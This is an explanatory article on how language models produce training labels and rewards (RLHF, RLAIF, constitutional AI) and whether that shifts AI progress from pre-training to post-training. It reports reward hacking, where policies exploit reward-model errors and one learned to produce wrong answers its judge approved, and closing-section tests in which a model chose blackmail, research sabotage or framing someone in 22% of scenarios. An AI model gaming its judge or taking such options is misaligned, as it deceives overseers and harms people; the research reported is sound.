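# Language models as labellers of training data, and whether they shift AI progress from pre-training to post-training

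## Pre-training, post-training and the role of labels

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, which turns the pre-trained network (the base model) into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems.

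Pre-training uses text that already exists, so it needs much less human work than post-training, which has mostly depended on labels. Labels are judgements attached to data for training, such as a preferred answer, a score, a correct solution or a mark on one step of an argument. People used to write almost all of them, but language models now write many. Some people therefore argue that human labelling no longer holds post-training back, and that AI progress can depend less on ever larger pre-training runs. Whether this follows depends partly on what labels do in training and what they cost.

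### Learning from text without labels

A language model gives a probability to a whole sequence of tokens by multiplying its predictions for each token in turn. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write this as

$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

where $s$ is a sequence of $k$ tokens, $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the training text. At a single position, a model that gave probability 0.5 to the token that really came next has a loss of 0.69. If it gave that token only 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

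Pre-training does not need annotators, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position, namely the next token. A trillion tokens of text therefore provide a trillion labelled examples. Developers still pay to collect and filter the text, and they pay heavily for computation.

Pre-training produces a model that continues documents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers prompted GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It replied with more writing assignments of the same kind, a plausible continuation of a web page of such assignments. The researchers chose the prompt to make the point, but it shows the gap between continuing a document and doing what a user wants, which post-training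 was meant to close.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Post-training takes two main forms. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and trains the base model to reproduce the answers. The loss is usually the same next-token loss as in pre-training, computed only on the answer. Each label is a whole written answer, so this kind of label takes the most work to produce. Liu and colleagues list other drawbacks. A fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt when what users want changes, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that an annotator could write down. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

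Reinforcement learning uses that asymmetry. The model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answer to a prompt. The answer then receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely and the rest less likely. No one has to write a good answer beforehand. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer or from another language model acting as a judge. In the pipeline that made the method standard for chatbots, it came from a model fitted to human preferences.

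### One prompt through the human-feedback pipeline

Liu and colleagues illustrate that pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a prompt from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The human prefers the second answer, and that preference is the label.

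It is a very thin piece of information. It does not record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply, and it does not certify that the preferred answer is good, only that it beat the alternative. A reward model has to recover a general standard from many thousands of such choices. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, removing the final layer that outputs token probabilities and putting in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

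$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers it. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the labelled pairs. Adding 5 to every reward would change none of the predictions, because they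 depend only on differences in score.

With the reward model fixed, the policy trains against it. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the dot in $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for all possible answers, $\rho$ is the distribution from which the prompts come, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over whatever its subscript names. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from that copy: it is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid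 x)\big)$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. An answer that the policy has become ten times as likely to give as the reference copy adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty, so the shift has to earn more reward than that to be worthwhile.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. A policy that maximises the score alone can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors, and keeping it near a known starting point limits that drift.

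Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used this pipeline to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Reward models fitted to one group's choices predicted the choices of labellers outside that group with about 70% accuracy, close to the 73% or so rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

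The 31,000 prompts in the last step had no human labels. The reward model, trained on human preferences, scored every answer the policy produced, even though people remember this pipeline for its human feedback.

### What a human label costs

A comparison costs more when a person makes it than when a language model does. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human preference between two summaries costs $0.67, based on a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. This excludes annotator training and any premium for experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 for one pair with three annotators. At that rate, the 36 pairs from a nine-answer prompt would cost about ¥227, though the paper gives a total of about ¥150. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, gives 2026 prices of around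 $1 or more for each piece of human preference data, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than a cent for a label from a language model.

Labelling costs far more when an expert has to write and check a solution. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 per item. At that price, the roughly 140,000 reinforcement-learning samples used to train MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, would have cost $14 million to label by hand, while the computation for the training run cost about $500,000. The $100 is a guess, and the developer may have paid a different amount. Even at $10 per item, the labels would have cost nearly three times as much as the computation.

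Zhu and Kang also estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computation that trained that year's leading models. This comparison overstates labelling's share of spending because it sets the entire revenue of labelling companies against the cost of final training runs alone. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024 and only about a tenth of that on final runs. If other developers divide their budgets similarly, labelling was still a large expense, but it cost only roughly a third as much as research computation.

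Delay may have mattered as much as price. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers discard a good part of the early batches while they settle the instructions, and they have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. Preferences help most when they compare answers from the current model or a close relative, and each round of training changes the model's answers, so developers who wanted to keep improving a model this way had to collect new data repeatedly. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 rounds of collection. Cost also affected the quality of the labels. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor because of cost, despite knowing that contractors disagreed on about a quarter of them.

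Factors other than labels also kept post-training small. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* that developers long treated reinforcement learning as a finishing step for behaviour and gave little thought to scaling it. An imperfect reward model also limits how long a policy can usefully train against it, however cheap the computation is.

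### Counting training compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the usual kind of language model the count is simple. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and that working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. The total is

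$$C\approx 6NT$$

with $C$ the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives $3.14\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The paper also states this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, one of which is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day.

Scaling pre-training means increasing $N$, $T$ or both. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best balance between them for a given compute budget. By one of its methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on about 220 billion, so a tenfold larger model needs roughly 110 times the compute. Developers have since gone well beyond that ratio of tokens to parameters for small models. According to *UberWeb* (2026),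 Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP. That is over five times the compute used to train GPT-3, although Qwen3-8B is less than a twentieth of its size. Some newer models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of the network for each token, and for those $N$ counts only the parameters in use.

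Supervised fine-tuning follows the same formula, with the demonstrations supplying the tokens, so developers scale it by using more demonstrations, longer ones or more passes over them. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the policy generates its own training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this compute into $2NT$ for generating the answers, $2NT$ for running the reference model that the KL penalty needs and $6NT$ for updating the policy. The total is $10NT$, or $8NT$ without a reference model. Here $T$ is the number of prompts, times the number of answers sampled for each, times the average length of prompt and answer together. A developer can scale this stage by increasing any of those quantities.

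The human-feedback stage used very little compute. InstructGPT's largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of supervised fine-tuning and 60 of reinforcement learning, the latter under 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had used. Yet contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' prompts, more work on existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This was an early argument for post-training, but it rested on narrow evidence. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the result mostly shows that people preferred the answers. Reinforcement learning on its own also lowered scores on several standard language tests until the researchers mixed some pre-training text back in. In 2025, Lai and colleagues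 still put the conventional share of post-training at less than 1% of all training compute.

Shen and colleagues trained small chess-playing models with 256 prompts per step, eight sampled answers per prompt and at most 3,072 tokens per answer. With the same settings, a model the size of Qwen3-8B would use at most about $5\times10^{17}$ FLOP per step, excluding prompt tokens. Matching the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-8B would take more than three million such steps, while the longest runs in the chess experiments had 5,000. Each step would also produce 2,048 answers that each need a reward. At a dollar per answer, human scoring would cost $2,048 per step and about $7 billion for a run that matched pre-training compute.

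## The argument that automated labelling moves progress to post-training

A reinforcement-learning run as large as a pre-training run would need more scored answers than any developer would pay people to produce, so its rewards have to come from elsewhere. Nesov (2024) suggested in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* that language models might soon provide most of the labels. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

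### Nesov's post

Post-training at the time mixed human-labelled data with synthetic data, which a model generates. Nesov accepted that human labels improved quality significantly, but thought they were slow to collect and scaled poorly, while the automated parts of synthetic data scaled easily. Models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also usually understood what they read, unlike weaker models, and o1 did better still. Nesov inferred that human data might at some point become mostly unnecessary, "even if it still slightly helps". Post-training would then run automatically and could use more compute.

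The weakest step in the argument is the one from reading well to labelling well. A labeller has to read well, because misreading the prompt, the answer or its instructions makes its labels noisy. But it also has to notice mistakes, and a reader can understand every sentence of a proof without noticing that one line does not follow from the line before. The conclusion can still hold if human labels are better, as long as the difference is too small to justify their cost and delay.

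Nesov used o1 as evidence that a model of GPT-4's scale could learn long, useful reasoning in post-training. This is weak evidence about who can do the labelling, and Nesov thought that o1 itself might have needed many human labels. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a broader claim when the company announced o1. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a forum post about the announcement, quotes Brown as writing "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining." In the next sentence, Brown explains that developers could now also scale inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. This claim is about longer thinking and does not mention labels.

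Nesov expected a new level of pre-training scale within months, and suggested that models at that level might make automated labelling good enough. The labeller would then depend on pre-training, and Nesov did not argue that larger pre-training runs would stop mattering. The claim that automated labelling lets progress depend less on pre-training goes further than Nesov's post.

### Open-weight models that nobody has fully tested

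Nesov worried mainly about open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the models or train them further. If Meta released Llama 4, its next open model, without reasoning training, the model might look about as harmless as earlier ones. But if automated labelling then made o1-style training cheap, other people could apply it to the published weights and get a much more capable model. Nesov called this gap in capability an overhang.

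In a reply under the post, Nesov argued that outside evaluators would test the model as released, without adding reasoning training. Their results could justify publishing the weights, which a few months later could exceed every threshold the tests were meant to detect. Meta could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

Events happened in a different order. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and those of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, a method for reasoning training was already public. DeepSeek had trained R1's reasoning mostly with programs that checked answers, so cheap reasoning training did not depend on chatbots becoming good labellers.

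The overhang was real. Nesov later estimated that V3 took about $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a quarter of the $2\times10^{25}$ used for the original GPT-4, but V3 and R1 reached roughly the level of GPT-4 and o1. An evaluation of V3 alone in December would not have measured what reasoning training added a month later.

### The AlphaZero comparison

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. Nesov took this to show that a system can gain capability from compute alone.

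AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the game's result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore many continuations and produces an improved set of probabilities $q_a$. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

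$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a q_a\log p_a$$

The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to favour the same moves as the search. A program computes both labels, $z$ and $q_a$. More compute produces more games and therefore more labels, and a better network improves the next round of searches.

A language model that trains against an AI judge follows a similar loop, but the judge can be wrong. The rules of chess always determine the result correctly, so AlphaZero could train against them indefinitely. No such rules determine whether a summary of an article is good, and if the judge overrates long or confident summaries, the model learns to write those. AlphaZero's search also relies on exact rules to work out where each move leads. For open-ended writing, the nearest substitute is to sample many answers and keep the one the same judge rates highest, which may not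 be the best.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent that improved as fast as it did, which kept its games at a useful difficulty. A language model instead needs a person or another model to keep writing new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. AlphaZero could also start from random parameters, because even random play produces a winner in some games. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so developers start from a base model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. The comparison therefore holds best for mathematics and programming, where programs can check many answers, but even there a language model needs pre-training.

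One commenter on *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* thought synthetic data would have the opposite effect. Research had found that models degrade when they train on too much AI-generated text, so good human data might become more valuable. A reply pointed out that the degradation does not seem to happen when developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. The objection also applies less to labels than to text. In reinforcement learning, the judge rewards some of the policy's answers and penalises others, which adds information that the answers alone lack. This only helps if the judge is right often enough.

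### Patel's earlier version

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) made a similar case nearly nine months before Nesov, in the form of a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, was concerned with a shortage of text for pre-training. The sceptic estimates that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take $10^{35}$ FLOP and about 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. The believer replies that models can generate their own data as long as they are better at judging reasoning than at producing it from scratch, which the believer thinks they clearly are.

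The believer also explains why reinforcement learning might start to work at a certain level of ability. Once a model can write a correct 500-line program one time in 100, training can reward the correct attempts. The success rate then rises to 10 in 100 and later to 90 in 100, and the model moves on to 1,000-line programs.

This account depends heavily on the first successes. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and writes $n$ independent answers, the chance of at least one success is

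$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, a batch of 8 answers contains a success about 8% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 47% of the time. If $p$ is one in a million, even 64 answers contain a success less than 0.01% of the time. When every answer fails, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them, so the algorithm cannot learn which was better. A judge that gives partial credit can help, but only if the policy produces answers that deserve some credit. It may take a larger base model to raise $p$ enough for the policy to learn the task.

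Patel's sceptic makes the stronger objection that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, and that nobody had shown it adding new ones. Patel personally gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, but thought the prospects looked very poor if synthetic data failed. By the end of 2025 Patel had doubts about the growth of reinforcement learning itself. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this preparation would be pointless if models were soon to learn on the job.

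### Why developers kept buying human labels

If AI feedback works about as well as human feedback and costs far less, companies should have switched to it quickly. In another LessWrong thread, written after the release of o1, a participant asked why apparently only Anthropic had adopted constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. Someone replied that Meta's report on Llama 3 suggested models could produce most of the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, but that human preferences were still better. The same person added that companies selling human data were still in business, so their customers evidently did not think it useless.

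Those purchases are reasonable evidence that human labels were worth paying for in 2024, but they don't show how much of the work people did themselves. The participant who had asked about constitutional AI also mentioned a newspaper report about contractors hired to write 27,000 question-and-answer pairs for Meta, some of whom had used ChatGPT. Meta's researchers noticed because many of the answers sounded alike. A contractor who asked a chatbot which of two answers was better would be much harder to detect.

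### From judging outcomes to judging steps

A comment under *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* describes how automated judgement could make models more capable. First, an automated judge assesses outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, a poem is good or a code change fixes the reported fault. Developers use those judgements to train another model that estimates how much each reasoning step contributes to a good outcome. They then train the policy to produce steps that this model rates highly.

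Step labels matter because a single score at the end of a long solution does not show where the solution went wrong. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that rewarding individual steps led to significantly better performance than rewarding outcomes alone. OpenAI paid people to label those steps. *o1s successful marriage* (2024), a blog post about o1, quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who avoided that expense by estimating the step labels from outcomes.

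Their method starts from a partly finished solution. The model continues it $K$ times from step $t$, and the estimated value of the solution so far is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_{t,k}$$

where $c_{t,k}$ is 1 if continuation $k$ ends correctly and 0 if it does not. Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations succeed after the third step but only 2 of 16 after the fourth. The estimate drops from 0.75 to about 0.13, so the fourth step is probably a mistake. A ten-step solution needs 160 continuations, which replaces an annotator's time with computation. This is the kind of exchange that the argument for automated post-training needs.

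The estimates can credit a wrong step if the model often reaches the right answer anyway, and give no credit to an excellent step if the model cannot complete the solution from there. The method also needs a reliable way to check the outcome, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for poetry.

The commenter expected "a few more years of base model scaling" to improve judges until they could evaluate important outcomes that they could not produce. The comment leaves two possibilities open. Larger base models might reason well with little extra training, which would make o1's advance obsolete. Or reinforcement learning might improve models a great deal before the judge's feedback stopped helping, however fast base models grew. Only the second possibility would make progress less dependent on pre-training.

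### Six premises

The full argument, from AI labels to a smaller role for pre-training, needs six premises:

1. AI labels match human labels. They have to be close enough, on work that people can judge, that replacing people costs little quality.
2. Models can judge work that they cannot produce. Otherwise a judge can bring a weaker policy up to its own level but cannot take it much further.
3. The signal survives heavy optimisation. A judge may agree with people on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy finds after long training against it.
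4. Labels were the bottleneck. If developers were short of good tasks, stable algorithms or compute, cheaper labels would change little.
5. Reinforcement learning turns compute into capability. Each large increase in training has to keep adding useful skill, beyond a quick early gain.
6. The gains do not need a larger base model. If longer reinforcement learning only pays on top of more pre-training, developers have to scale both.

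Nesov's post supports the first directly and the fifth through o1. It assumes the fourth when it says that automated post-training "gets to use more compute". Patel's believer adds the second. Neither gives much support to the sixth.

A program that checks answers can replace the AI judge in the first two premises. It makes the fifth premise easier to satisfy in mathematics and programming, but success there is weak evidence about AI labels. For example, R1 showed that reinforcement learning could add a lot to a base model, but it didn't show that a language model could have supplied the rewards.

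### Three meanings of "shift"

People who say that progress is shifting to post-training may mean that post-training takes a larger share of training compute, that it produced most of the recent gains, or that a larger pre-training run now adds less than before. The third is a claim about marginal returns, the extra capability that comes from extra compute. The table shows what would have to be true, under each meaning, for automated labelling to be the cause.

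| Premise | Larger share of compute | Most of the recent gains | Lower returns to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels match human labels | Closely enough for developers to use them | Yes | Yes |
| Models can judge work they cannot produce | No | Only where a policy overtook its judge | Yes |
| The signal survives heavy optimisation | Developers must expect it to | In the runs so far | In much longer runs |
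| Labels were the bottleneck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning turns compute into capability | Developers must expect it to | In the runs so far | In much longer runs |
| The gains do not need a larger base model | No | No | Yes |

A larger share of compute going to post-training is the easiest of these to establish, because it only requires measuring how much compute each stage uses. It is also the weakest evidence that progress has moved, since developers could devote much of their compute to reinforcement learning and then find that it improves models less than they hoped.

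The stage of training that produced recent gains can also differ from the stage where further investment would add the most. Suppose a small base model scores 30 on a test after light post-training and 50 after heavy reinforcement learning, a gain of 20 points that comes entirely from post-training. A larger base model scores 40 after light post-training. If heavy reinforcement learning raises its score to 70, the larger model's advantage grows from 10 points to 20, and pre-training has become more valuable. If its score rises only to 52, the advantage shrinks to 2 points. A developer can't tell which case is true from the small model's gain, because it is the same in both.

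A LessWrong commenter, writing after OpenAI released the small reasoning model o3-mini at the end of January 2025, accepted the recent gains but doubted that they would continue. Others had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. The commenter saw no demonstration that reinforcement learning would keep improving models at anything like the scale of pre-training. Useful problems might run out and the algorithms might break down, so the improvement could turn out to be a one-time gain. This was a fair reading of the small training runs that were public in early 2025, but those runs could not show what much larger ones would do. The commenter also thought that a one-time gain might be enough for very rapid AI progress within a few years, with the rest coming from larger base models.

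To find out whether the returns to pre-training have fallen, a researcher has to train base models of different sizes, give each both light and heavy post-training, and compare how much the larger ones gain.

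## How a language model produces labels and rewards

A language model can produce "AI labels" by comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, checking it against a list of criteria, rewriting it or grading it token by token. In the simplest substitution, which Liu and colleagues describe in statistical terms, the developer replaces $P_{\text{human}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, the same probability for a language model. The later steps of the human-feedback pipeline can stay the same. Other methods change more of the pipeline, and some do without a separate reward model.

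### Comparing two answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a paper from Google, uses a language model as a judge to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few labelled examples, then a post and two candidate summaries. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be 1 or 2. The paper takes the probabilities the judge gives those two tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, the rescaled values are 0.80 and 0.20.

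The order of the two summaries affects which one the judge chooses. The researchers used models from Google's PaLM 2 family as judges. When they swapped the summaries, the largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest model did so for 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

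Suppose that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.80, and still prefers A after the swap but only with probability 0.60. The average is

$$\bar p=\frac{0.80+0.60}{2}=0.70$$

This is a soft label, because it records a degree of preference and not just a winner. The reward model trains on it with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that counts both outcomes:

$$L=-\bar p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\bar p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

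where $m$ is the margin, the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If the margin is currently 0.5, then $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.622$, and the loss is

$$L=0.70\times0.474+0.30\times0.974\approx0.62$$

At this margin the reward model gives A a 62% chance of winning, which is below the judge's 70%, so training widens the margin. Training stops widening it at $\log(0.70/0.30)\approx0.85$, where the two probabilities agree and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. With a hard label that named A the winner, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and training would push the reward model's probability for A towards 100%, even though the judge gave A only 70%.

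Averaging also hides disagreement between the two orders. A judge that gave 0.95 in one order and 0.45 in the other would have changed its choice, but the soft label would still be 0.70. A developer who wants to discard such pairs has to keep both numbers.

Once the reward model has learned from these labels, the policy trains against it exactly as it would with human labels. People still write the judge's instructions. The more detailed version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* resembles a guide for human annotators and defines coherence, accuracy and coverage. The posts and candidate summaries came from an existing dataset, and human raters compared the finished policies.

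### Scoring answers during training

A reward model goes out of date as training changes the policy's answers, so developers kept collecting new comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* instead removes the reward model and has the judge score each answer as the policy produces it.

In that method the judge's prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability of each possible rating and calculate the average:

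$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

where $P(i\mid x,y)$ is the judge's probability of giving rating $i$ to answer $y$. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. A final step rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear. Taking the average keeps small differences between answers that a single whole-number rating would hide.

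The researchers used the same small judge for both methods. Annotators preferred summaries from the directly scored policy to those from a policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The researchers suggested that direct scoring did better because the judge's scores did not go out of date and because no accuracy was lost in training another model to reproduce them. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

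A score can also come from a yes-or-no question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use general questions such as "Is the answer correct?" that apply to every problem in a dataset. Their reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j} v_j\sum_{k} w_k\log p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives the desired reply to question $k$, and $v_j$ and $w_k$ are weights that a person sets for the judges and the questions. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts their average reward from each. Suppose that one judge gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to four answers. The rewards are about −0.11, −0.51, −0.69 and −1.61, and subtracting their average leaves 0.62, 0.22, 0.04 and −0.88. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one much less likely, while the third hardly changes.

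Rentschler and Roberts used this reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of a control run that checked answers against the correct ones. The judge was the current version of the policy being trained, so no stronger model supplied the labels. When training continued much longer, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge approved, and the gain disappeared. Grade-school problems are also easy for current models, so they are not a demanding test of a judge.

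### Constitutional AI

Comparing two bad answers does not produce a good one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic addressed this by having a language model rewrite its answers before it compared any. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. Instead of those labels, they used 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution.

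The critique-and-revision stage starts from a model that human feedback has already trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It goes as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer might name an app for the purpose.
2. The researchers add an instruction, drawn at random from the constitution, to identify what is harmful about the answer. The model writes a critique, for instance that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
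3. A further instruction asks for a rewrite that removes the harmful content. The model now advises against hacking the wifi.
4. The researchers repeat the critique and rewrite, drawing a new principle each time, until they have four revisions.
5. They fine-tune a base model on the prompts and revised answers, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions usually still improved the answer. For large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques partly because the critiques make the reasons for a change easier to inspect.

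The preference stage is a form of pairwise labelling. The model from the previous stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers give a judge the conversation, both answers and one randomly chosen principle, such as to pick the reply that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give. They turn the judge's probabilities for the two answers into a soft label, train a reward model on these labels and use that model for reinforcement learning.

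Soft labels worked much better than hard ones here. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, however, it usually stated which answer was better, and the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because policies trained on the unrestricted values gave more extreme answers. With this limit, the reward model is trained towards a margin of at most $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ on any pair. The labels still show which answer the judge preferred, but they lose most of the information about how confident it was.

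People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. A language model wrote the rest. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Only the harm labels came entirely from a language model, though the method is often described as removing human feedback altogether.

### Training on Anthropic's 2026 constitution

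Anthropic has used versions of this method for its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's new constitution* states that Claude uses the constitution to create training data: texts about it, conversations in which it might matter, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings continue the preference stage of 2022, but the other kinds of data go beyond labelling because Claude also writes the material.

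Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how much some of this material helped. They tested models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model they studied took the unethical option 22% of the time. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and used a judge to keep only those in which the model behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

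They then generated answers to such scenarios with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets of training examples showed good behaviour, but the second also gave better reasons for it. A judge that only passes or rejects answers can't add such reasons.

The most efficient dataset was quite different from the tests. It contained conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma and Claude replies. Claude drafts the user's request, reviews and improves it, writes a reply, and then rewrites the reply with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the rate to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. The rate was 19% without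 the final rewrite and 2% without the review of the user's request. Most of the benefit therefore came from the final rewrite, which is the same operation as in the revision stage of 2022 but with a much longer constitution.

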